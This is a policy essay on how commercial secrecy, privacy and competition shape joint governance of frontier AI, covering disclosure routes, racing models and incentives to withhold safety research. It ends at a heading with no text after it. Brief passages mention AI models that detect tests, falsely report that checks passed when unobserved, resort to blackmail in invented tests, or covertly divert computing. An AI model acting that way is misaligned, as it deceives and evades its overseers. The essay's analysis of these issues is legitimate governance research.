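# How commercial ownership, trade secrets and private data affect the joint governance of advanced AI

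## What AI companies keep private and what coordinated governance needs to know

The few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems also own most of the information that others need to judge how safe those systems are. People who work on AI policy call such a company a frontier developer, meaning a company or institute that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. Coordinated governance means rules, checks or limits on advanced AI that several companies or states adopt together, and it depends on facts about the systems it covers. For example, if two companies agree not to release any model with a certain dangerous ability, each needs some way of knowing whether the other's model has it. Two governments that sign a treaty face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Most of the relevant facts are in private files, and the owners have reasons,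 some of them good, for not sharing them.

### Who builds the leading models

At the end of 2026, the leading AI developers are American companies. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI. Google is also among the leaders. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design and finance, and thought Google's Gemini 4 Neon was much improved but still overrated.

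Universities and public laboratories produce few of the most notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, attributes more than 90% of the notable models of 2025 to industry. It also reports that openness has declined, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset size, training duration or parameter count (the number of learned values in a model, a rough measure of its size) for several of the largest systems.

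Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone may download, though none of the three leading developers does this with its best model. The data and training code behind open-weight models may stay private, but a few developers publish those too, as the non-profit Allen Institute for AI does with its OLMo series.

### What the companies hold

| What the company holds | Why it is worth money | What other people could learn from it |
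|---|---|---|
| Model weights: the learned numbers that make up a trained model | Whoever has them can run and alter the model without paying to train it | A regulator or scientist could test the model directly and study its inner workings; a rival would have the product |
| Training methods: code, settings, order of steps | They get more ability out of the same chips | A scientist could trace a fault to the step that caused it; a rival could copy the recipe |
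| Training data | It costs a great deal to collect, license and clean | A regulator could look for dangerous or personal material; a scientist could check whether test questions had slipped in |
| Usage records: what people ask and what the model answers | They show what customers want and can supply material for the next model | A regulator could see how often people misuse the model; a rival could see which markets pay |
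| Test results | They show weak points before customers find them | A regulator could see which dangerous abilities the model has; a rival could see how far behind it is |
| Incident records | They help engineers fix faults, and in the wrong hands they cost sales | A scientist could learn what fails in practice; an attacker could learn what works |
| Models in use only inside the company | They speed up the company's own research | A regulator would get early notice of new abilities; a rival would get a preview of the next product |

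A leak of model weights is complete and permanent because nobody can recall a copied file. Training methods leak more slowly. A rival can copy some of a model's skill without access to its code through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers guard against this partly by hiding the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Outside scientists would like to read these traces because they can help explain how a model came to do something harmful.

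Test results matter most to anyone trying to write common rules. Frontier developers do a good deal of safety research, which is work on making AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse, and it includes tests for dangerous abilities. Many also publish a safety framework, a written plan for assessing and limiting severe risks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. But according to AI News, Stanford's index found that developers rarely report their safety tests on a common set of benchmarks, which makes it effectively impossible to compare most models. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests can miss a dangerous ability. A regulator can therefore learn little from a pass mark alone and would also want to see how the company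 ran the test, which is what the company is least keen to show.

The public AI Incident Database lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 the year before, but it includes only incidents that have become public. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. An outsider could hardly have established that without OpenAI's logs.

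Models used only inside a company are the hardest for outsiders to see. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would run first inside the firms that built them, and found that governance of this use appeared to be absent. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that most legal duties begin when a company releases a system to customers, so few apply to a model used only internally. California and the European Union (EU) now ask for some reporting on internal use, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither specifies what the reports should contain.

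Charnock and colleagues propose a list of information for AI companies to share, including the share of a company's computing that goes to its internal models, how long those models work without a person steering them, and what proportion of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. An outsider could use these figures to judge how fast a company is automating its own research. A rival could also learn from them that a new training run had begun, well before any release, and might speed up its own work in response. To reduce this risk, Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public rough summaries and giving regulators and trusted third parties the details, under confidentiality agreements where needed. This seems workable for most of the list, but they concede that it does not help a company that mainly fears alarming the regulator.

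### Profit, security and privacy

Companies keep this material private for three reasons. The first is profit, because disclosure would help a rival or make a customer think less of the product. The law protects some of this material as trade secrets, roughly information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to keep secret. The second is security, because disclosure would help someone steal the weights, bypass a safeguard or copy an attack. The third is privacy, because the records concern people who never agreed to their release.

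The same document often falls under all three. For example, a customer might get a model to write working malware over several days. The company's internal report on this would contain the customer's name and messages, the malware, and probably a description of the monitoring system that caught the customer and how late it did so.

Companies may withhold information to protect profit, security or privacy, and each reason calls for a different remedy. If the worry is profit, an official bound to confidentiality can read the whole report with little harm to the company, since officials do not sell competing models. If the worry is security, every extra reader adds some risk, however honest they are, but the worry fades once engineers have fixed the flaw. Privacy concerns do not fade in that way, so the company needs to remove passages before others read a document, or give totals in place of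 individual records. When a company blacks out a page and gives only "security" as the reason, readers cannot tell whether it is protecting a password or hiding something embarrassing.

Helen Toner of CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, told a congressional subcommittee in 2025 that the US government has a critical interest in protecting the trade secrets of its leading AI companies, and an equally critical interest in monitoring what they build. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that the two need not conflict. Her argument is persuasive when companies keep secrets to protect profits, but less so when they do it for security, because giving the government a copy of a dangerous file creates another copy that could be stolen.

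### Why safety knowledge is a public good

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded. A stable climate is the usual example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI. The developer pays to make a system safe, but everyone benefits, including competitors who paid nothing, so markets may supply too little safety.

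Suppose a new test for a dangerous ability costs $10 million to develop and would save each of six companies $4 million in accidents and repairs. Together they would save $24 million, so the test is worth developing. But a company that paid for it alone would lose $6 million overall, so each does better to wait for another to pay, which economists call free-riding. In general, with *n* companies, a cost *c* and a benefit *b* to each, the research is worth doing for the group if *nb* is greater than *c*, but a company will do it alone only if *b* is greater than *c*. Research whose cost lies between *b* and *nb* therefore goes undone. Counting the benefit to the public, which companies leave out of their accounts, would widen this range.

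If one company has enough at stake, however, *b* exceeds *c* for that company alone, and it will contribute whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues call states in this position a "privileged group", and a leading developer with much to lose from an accident might be in a similar position.

Everyone could use a company's safety result without using it up, but the company can keep it from them. Under Blomquist and colleagues' classification, that makes the result a club good, like an academic journal, and it becomes a public good only when the company releases it. Companies may therefore do too little safety research, and they may also publish too few of their findings. A government grant that pays for the research doesn't address the second problem unless it requires publication.

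Finally, some safety knowledge can also help people build or misuse a stronger system. Blomquist and colleagues call this entanglement, and see a conflict between sharing safety advances and limiting the spread of risky capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international meeting of AI scientists, notes that certain safety advances give hardly any competitive edge, and that companies could share these much as Boeing and Airbus share aviation safety information. A method for recording near misses is probably one such advance, but a test that works by getting a model to design a weapon is not.

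### Five routes out of the company

AI companies can share information with each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, but only on those already publicly available, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025).

AI developers can share private information with outside evaluators, who test a developer's models or examine its safety practices but are not employed by it. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have each promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

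A company can also report to a government, because a law requires it or by choice, and it can publish to everyone. The fifth route is for states to share information with each other. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* describes a joint warning in June 2026 from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The warning named no AI company. A state can only pass on what it knows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks policymakers to set up regular reporting from frontier developers in areas of shared global interest, which could give states more to share.

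### One dangerous finding, followed along each route

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) describes a hypothetical case ("dual-use" here means useful for both attack and defence). Partway through training, a developer discovers that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It tells a coordinating office in the US government, which passes the report to CISA, the cyber-defence agency. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Federal agencies and the developer then use the model to find and patch weaknesses. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, but achieves very little.

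In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. The newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses.

The government needed the most detail. It needed to know which schemes were weak and how weak, with enough evidence to check the claim, and roughly how soon others might find the same weaknesses. The companies say they reported promptly and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. They are not publishing the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot judge how prompt they were. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* lists what might have held them back: fear that officials would leak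 trade secrets, legal exposure if a model had worked out classified information, and the lack of an obvious office to call. The paper relied partly on a US reporting order that is no longer in force.

Other developers needed to know what to look for in their own models and what to stop their products from helping with, but not the method. Companies often withhold such information because they fear losing intellectual property or are unsure whether competition law allows them to share it. Secrecy gives limited protection. Two companies found these weaknesses independently, and they accept in their statement that American labs are not the only ones doing such research.

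An outside evaluator would need the attack itself and probably the unreleased model, which is more than a rival would need. The companies have sensibly restricted access to the findings, but this means few people can judge whether "no immediate threat" is right, and the statement mentions no outside evaluator who has confirmed it.

Banks and software firms needed to know what to replace and by when, and ordinary people needed to know whether their money was safe. None of them needed the method, which the companies are withholding. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the warning still went badly. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), citing confidential information from AI companies, urged a faster move to new encryption, starting immediately, and eight technology companies backed the call. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices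 said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Bitcoin plunged that week, and shares in cybersecurity firms soared.

Publishing an attack in full is simpler when nobody depends on the system it breaks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described in detail two attacks that affected no system in use, one on a proposed signature scheme and the other on a cut-down version of a widely used cipher.

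Financial incentives also complicate public warnings. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies trying to convince investors that business is sound while assuring governments that their models are safe enough. A company about to sell shares has to consider how an alarming announcement will affect the share price. The announcement might lower the price, or it might advertise how powerful the model is.

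Finally, other states rely on much the same cryptography, so they needed the list of weak schemes and enough proof to justify the expense of replacing them. But an enemy could use that proof if it leaked, and a government that hears of a flaw first may be tempted to keep it secret for its own spies to use. Neither the companies' statement nor the account by Caputo and colleagues mentions any briefing for foreign governments, so Brazil's central bank, for example, may have had only the public warning.

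## How competition for commercial leadership affects speed and safety

Frontier developers compete to sell the most capable AI system, and each has a reason to hurry because the leader can expect more customers and investment. They also share a reason to be careful, because a catastrophe caused by one company's system could ruin all of them. Economists have built several models of this situation, and in most of them the companies go faster than they would if they set the pace together.

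At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these remarks to mean that each company would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals do too.

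### A model of three racing companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the problem with a model of a future "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research, meaning work that makes AI systems more able, whatever its effect on safety. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and customers use the rest. The more computing power a company uses for capability research, the sooner it reaches the end of the period.

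The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, or a failure on that scale. A company runs some risk every month it has a powerful AI model in use, and more whenever it trains a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both risks. A company that goes slowly knows more about safety when it reaches each level of ability, but it also spends more months exposed to the risk at that level. Delay therefore helps only if the added knowledge reduces risk by more than the longer exposure increases it.

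Gan adds up the risk over the whole period into a cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a hazard of 1.39 means a probability of 75%. The central quantity is the value of a month, *V*, the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes. If *V* is 1% a month, a month's delay lowers *H* by 0.01. In the baseline, *V* is large when companies move fast and shrinks as they slow down.

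Four other numbers determine how fast the companies go.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of companies | 3 |
| *r* | Discount rate: how much value a payoff loses for each month it is late | 0.25% a month |
| *κ* | Contest sensitivity: how strongly a head start improves a company's odds of winning the prize | 0.075 a month |
| *π* | Prize share: the part of the industry's total value that goes only to the winner | 0.5 |

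If no catastrophe occurs, each company receives a basic value *B*, and one also wins a prize *Π* for commercial leadership. The prize's share of the industry's total value is *π* = *Π*/(*Π* + *NB*), where *N* is the number of companies. Gan sets the prize at three times *B*, so *π* is one half with three companies. A *κ* of 0.075 means that each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A company a year ahead of two level rivals therefore has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three are level.

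### Why racing companies turn down useful delay

Suppose one company considers speeding up enough to finish a month earlier. Its profits arrive a month sooner, which is worth *r*. It also takes some of the chance of winning from its *N* − 1 rivals, and when the companies are level this adds *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* to the value of its expected payoff. Against these gains it has to set the extra danger. Only one *N*th of the industry's hazard comes from this company's research, so finishing a month earlier adds only *V*/*N*. The company stops speeding up when the danger equals the gains:

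*V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if that month would reduce the hazard by at least that amount.

Now suppose a common rule sets the same research share for every company. They all arrive together, so none gets ahead and none has reason to hurry for the prize. The rule also slows them all at once, so each month of delay brings the full reduction in hazard. The only cost of waiting is *r*, so the companies' joint profit is highest at the research share where *V* = *r*.

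In the baseline, *Nr* is 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%, and *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%. They add up to a racing hurdle of about 8.3% a month, 33 times the 0.25% at which a common rule stops. A month of delay that removed 5% would leave every company better off if they all took it, but each company would refuse it if deciding alone.

The common rule here is the best one for the companies. Gan leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe, which are a reason to go even slower, and the public's gains from having better AI sooner, which are a reason to go faster.

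### How much the race changes

| Situation | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

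Even with a research share of only 0.06%, the companies finish within six years, because Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. By the end, 0.06% of it is more than the whole stock they started with. A rule that causes at most a year of delay would probably be easier to get politicians to accept, but it leaves the odds of catastrophe nearly even.

More competitors make the race faster in this model. The racing hurdle is 5.0% a month for two companies, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Each new company is another rival to take the prize from, and reduces the share of the total hazard that any one company is responsible for. Gan also tried assuming that each new company adds a fixed amount of danger. Individual companies may then slow down as the industry grows, but total risk still rose in every case from one company to five.

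Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks.) In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is spread over more companies, more of it goes to speed. They also find a critical market size above which companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A summary from their university, UChicago Harris (2026), explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

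In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few competitors, they can also make it safer, because companies spend some of the extra resources on safety. Limiting companies' access to computing power, as many people propose, could therefore make AGI less safe when there are few competitors. Both this model and Gan's support having fewer competitors, whereas competition authorities usually want more.

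A single company that slows down achieves much less than a common rule. If one of Gan's three companies cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the same limit would bring if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect rivals to slow down when one company convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model the response depends on the size of the prize, so a company that slows down to set an example can't count on the others to follow. When the companies are close to level, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down if *Π*/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. In the baseline both sides equal 3, so a small act of restraint has no effect on rivals.

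Requiring more safety research helps to a limited extent. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing on safety, perhaps because of audits like those in the White House accord of September 2026, the probability of catastrophe in the race would fall from 75% to 54%. The companies would offset part of the benefit by putting all their remaining computing into capability research. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would lower the probability to about 4%.

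### What happens if companies publish everything at once

Gan's most surprising result is that, without secrecy, speed would no longer improve a company's chance of winning the prize. If every company published each capability finding as soon as it made it, an arrangement Gan calls open source in its ideal form, all the companies would work from the same stock of knowledge and none could get ahead.

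Publication also changes how much of the danger each company takes into account. One company's extra research now brings everybody's arrival forward by one *N*th as much as if all the companies had done it, and raises the shared hazard by the same fraction. The fraction therefore cancels out of the company's calculation, and the company stops at *V* = *r*, where a common rule would have put it, without being ordered to slow down. If the companies kept their research separate and only the prize disappeared, they would stop at *V* = *Nr* instead, with research at 0.33% and a 12% chance of catastrophe.

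The slowdown happens partly because a firm might not invent something it could not patent. Trade secrecy lets a company profit from being ahead, and in this model companies race mostly because they hope to be ahead.

Gan acknowledges that real releases fall short of the ideal in three ways. A company that delays publication keeps its head start in the meantime, which restores part of the race. Companies can also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. And published findings reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. Gan also counts only loss of control and comparable failures as catastrophes, so the calculation omits the harm that criminals and hostile governments could do with the same findings. The result helps explain why companies race more than it supports publishing everything.

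A narrower use of the same idea may be more practical. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that companies spend a minimum share of their computing, perhaps 25%, on safety research and publish the results and most of the code. Officials often can't tell safety research from capability research, but under this rule they would hardly need to, because a company that passed off capability work as safety research would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. However, companies might keep their best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, and researchers would then learn less about the companies' real systems.

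### How far the figures depend on assumptions

Gan describes the baseline as a scenario, and its most striking figures are inputs. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example in the same AI Futures Project post, whose writers gave them "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about both speed and danger. Gan assumed that racing companies would use half of their computing for capability research, then chose *κ* to produce that share. The model therefore provides no evidence that a race would take 18 months or have a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. It contributes a comparison between racing and following a common rule, given those inputs.

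For some inputs, no value of *κ* makes companies settle on 50%. This happens in four situations:

- the full-speed takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months;
- the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%;
- a 12-month pause for safety research would still leave the probability above about 49% (the baseline is 40%);
- more than about 79% of the hazard comes from having models in use, with the remainder from training new ones.

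The race does not necessarily go away in these cases. A short takeoff concentrates the danger in fewer months, so hurrying through it avoids more exposure. If *κ* stays at 0.075, companies facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months put 95% of their computing into research. When the probability of catastrophe is low, discounting and the uncounted share of the hazard are enough to push research past 50% of computing, even with no prize. This second case matters because, as Gan notes, surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for that probability. Gan argues that the model's figure should be higher than these estimates because it assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens. That is reasonable, but it does not show that the right figure is above 11.8%.

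The most important assumption is that safety research progresses while companies wait. If it made no progress, delay would only add months of exposure, *V* would be negative, and companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Anyone who doubts that safety researchers would use the extra time well therefore has good reason to doubt the whole argument for delay.

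Gan also asks how much of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between racing and a common rule comes from the prize, and how much from companies counting only part of the danger. The two causes multiply each other, so the prize's share depends on which is removed first. Removing the prize first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If each company first has to count all the hazard that its own research adds, the probability drops to 33%, and removing the prize after that accounts for only 39% of the original gap. The prize's share averages 65% over the two orders.

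With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the racing hurdle is about 7 times the hurdle under a common rule, down from 33 times. The prize explains 69% of the gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second, an average of 44%. The prize is therefore the main cause of the excess speed if AI is very dangerous, but if the danger is more moderate, more of the excess comes from companies ignoring harm to one another.

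### What rivals know about each other

Coordinated governance usually involves companies revealing more about themselves. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason to worry about such disclosure. In its model, each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first, so a team can make up for weak capability by skimping on safety. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The teams' "enmity", *e*, ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

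For two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both. A leading team that can see how close its rival is knows how much safety it must give up to stay ahead, and when the two are nearly level, it gives up almost all safety. Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions, including that when enmity is low and capability counts for little, teams that know both capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own.

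The finding depends on the slightest lead guaranteeing a win. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) allowed chance to affect who wins and found that information has two opposite effects. Rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut more corners when they learn they are close. Public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead was very likely to decide the race. Under Gan's baseline, even a full year's lead is far from decisive, raising a company's chance of winning from 33% to 55%. But Gan fitted this figure to an assumed speed and did not observe it in a market.

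Companies can also hide how fast they are moving. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can each move at any speed from zero to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate slower than full speed. Danger begins when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge. If the danger is low compared with the profits from moving ahead, the companies race. If it is high enough, they have an interest in keeping pace with safety knowledge and none in racing at full speed whatever happens. In between, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do.

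Secrecy can undermine cooperation in this middle range. Each company keeps to the safe pace because it expects its rival to start racing if it cheats. But if new models stay inside the company for *L* months before release, a company that cheats can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. For example, if safety knowledge advances at half of full speed and models stay internal for six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. If the lag is long enough, the lead is worth more than continued cooperation, and the companies abandon the safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag by revealing progress before release. If the danger is too low, though, even complete openness will not keep the companies to the safe pace.

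Faster detection doesn't always help either. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both companies may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects the other to respond in time if it stops. A shorter delay tempts each company to stop only after the other has. When the companies trust each other moderately, a small improvement in monitoring can therefore prevent an early stop that would otherwise have happened, and only a much larger improvement makes it possible again. When they trust each other very little, they race to disaster anyway.

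In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once and can't react to each other afterwards, so the leader can use information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. AI companies watch and respond to each other for years, which is closer to what Fudenberg and Koh describe. This suggests that a governance scheme should prioritize showing whether each company is keeping to an agreed limit, and be more cautious about telling close rivals exactly how far apart they are.

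### Whether customers, courts and reputation reward safety

The opposing view is that ordinary business pressures make safety profitable. A bank won't buy a model that leaks its files, courts can order a company to pay for the harm it causes, and a bad accident makes it harder for a company to win customers and recruit staff. If these pressures are strong, companies would compete for customers partly on safety, and the safest company may also become the market leader.

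The race models provide little evidence against this because they mostly leave customers out. In Gan's model, companies earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period. When four companies race, each spends 95% of its computing on capability research and 5% on safety, leaving none for customers, which no real company could afford for long. The model includes the risk of losing everything in a catastrophe, but not the risk of losing a contract after a small accident.

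The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* supports a calmer view of AI races in general. It argues that AI will transform society over decades, that people and organisations will remain mostly in control, and that accidents and arms races need different remedies from those designed for a superintelligence. Over decades, customers and courts would have many chances to punish a careless company, and there might be no single prize to win. Fast progress in the laboratory does not refute the essay, because it distinguishes progress in AI methods from their slower adoption. But the dangers in Gan's model come from systems that companies use for their own research, and companies can be using those long before most customers have adopted AI.

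Self-driving cars provide some evidence that carelessness can be expensive for a company. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. A regulator imposed much of the cost, however, and IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* warns that without enough regulation and clear industry standards, companies in this field will cut corners to get to market quickly. Car crashes are also unusually easy to trace, because they happen in public to a particular person and the car often carries the company's name. It is much harder to establish that a chatbot helped someone write malware, or which chatbot it was.

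Liability could make a large difference in theory. Gan calculates that the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33% when each company counts all the hazard that its own research adds, which works much like a liability rule between companies. A rule that also made companies pay for harm to the public would presumably cut the probability further. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would find it easier to keep to a safe pace if they bore any of society's losses. In practice, however, a company can't pay more than it owns, and after the worst disasters there may be no court to make it pay. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, calculates how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again, and expects smaller disasters to have little deterrent effect because they don't reduce the prize for winning.

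An experiment with human players gives reason to doubt that penalties alone are enough. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference.

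The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had just done so. Players also tended to take more risks when behind than when ahead, although the evidence for this was weaker. These patterns need to be tested in a new experiment, because the researchers looked for them only after their predictions had failed. People playing for small sums may also behave differently from companies with lawyers and shareholders. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that a rival's behaviour can matter more than the size of the penalty.

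Buyers can reward safety only if they can tell which model is safer. At present they mostly can't, because most developers' safety results are not comparable. So a company that spends heavily on safety has trouble proving it to buyers, and a careless rival can make the same claims for less money. Buyers can easily see which model is more capable, so they tend to reward capability instead.

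## Publishing and exchanging safety research between companies

Customers have trouble comparing the safety of AI models, and the companies that build them have similar trouble. Each frontier developer tests its own models and develops its own remedies, and much of what it learns would be useful to the others. A developer can publish a finding, share it privately, or say nothing.

### From discovery to publication, exchange or silence

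Suppose a researcher discovers that the company's coding model skips its checks and reports that they passed, but only when the context suggests nobody will look. The researcher first has to decide whether to write this up, since a proper paper means repeating the experiment on several models and answering the obvious objections. That can take weeks, which the researcher could spend on the next experiment. Much safety research probably stays unpublished for this reason alone.

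If the researcher does write a paper, other staff review it. Managers ask whether a rival could use the method to improve its products. Security staff ask whether an attacker could exploit the fault, lawyers ask whether a customer could sue over it, and the press office considers how the media would report it. A paper that describes a fault and a remedy probably passes review more easily than one that describes only the fault.

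The company then decides whom to tell. If the fault affects only its own model and engineers have already fixed it, publishing does the company little harm beyond some embarrassment. If rival models probably have the same fault and nobody has a fix, a private warning is safer. If the paper would reveal a valuable training method, the company may tell nobody.

Finally, the company decides when to publish. A paper that appears six months late still helps scientists, but by then other companies may have trained new models with the fault it describes.

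### Commercial reasons for silence

Some researchers use the term "safety hoarding" for keeping a useful safety finding private for commercial gain. A technique that makes a model more reliable is a selling point while rivals lack it. Publishing a frank account of a model's fault, however, gives regulators and journalists something to use against the company. When Anthropic described tests in which its Claude models resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios, some news coverage treated this as a fault of Claude in particular, and other companies probably noticed. Hoarding leads research teams to repeat each other's work, and rivals build stronger models without the withheld technique.

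Companies can have a commercial reason to keep methods of preventing catastrophes secret, because the same methods often prevent ordinary faults. For example, a model that covertly diverts computing power to a task nobody gave it is a warning of something worse, and it also increases the customer's bill. Similarly, self-driving car companies are reluctant to share crash data partly because they see knowing how to avoid crashes as a competitive advantage. A company gains less from keeping a method secret if it prevents only catastrophes, since a bank that switches to a safer supplier hardly changes the risk to the world and so has little reason to pay for that protection.

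Direct evidence that companies withhold research is scarce, since outsiders can't count unpublished papers. In the best-known case, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The new rules imposed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Former scientists said the company was reluctant to release work that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look weak beside OpenAI's. It also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

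DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research while balancing its strategic and competitive interests. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) attributes the story to seven current and former scientists. All three accounts rely on one Financial Times report, which covered AI research in general and so doesn't show how many safety papers the rules delayed.

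Google and other companies promised at an international summit in 2024 to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks. But in March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. Google published a simplified six-page card three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google called the early version a "preview", but the public was already using it.

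### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

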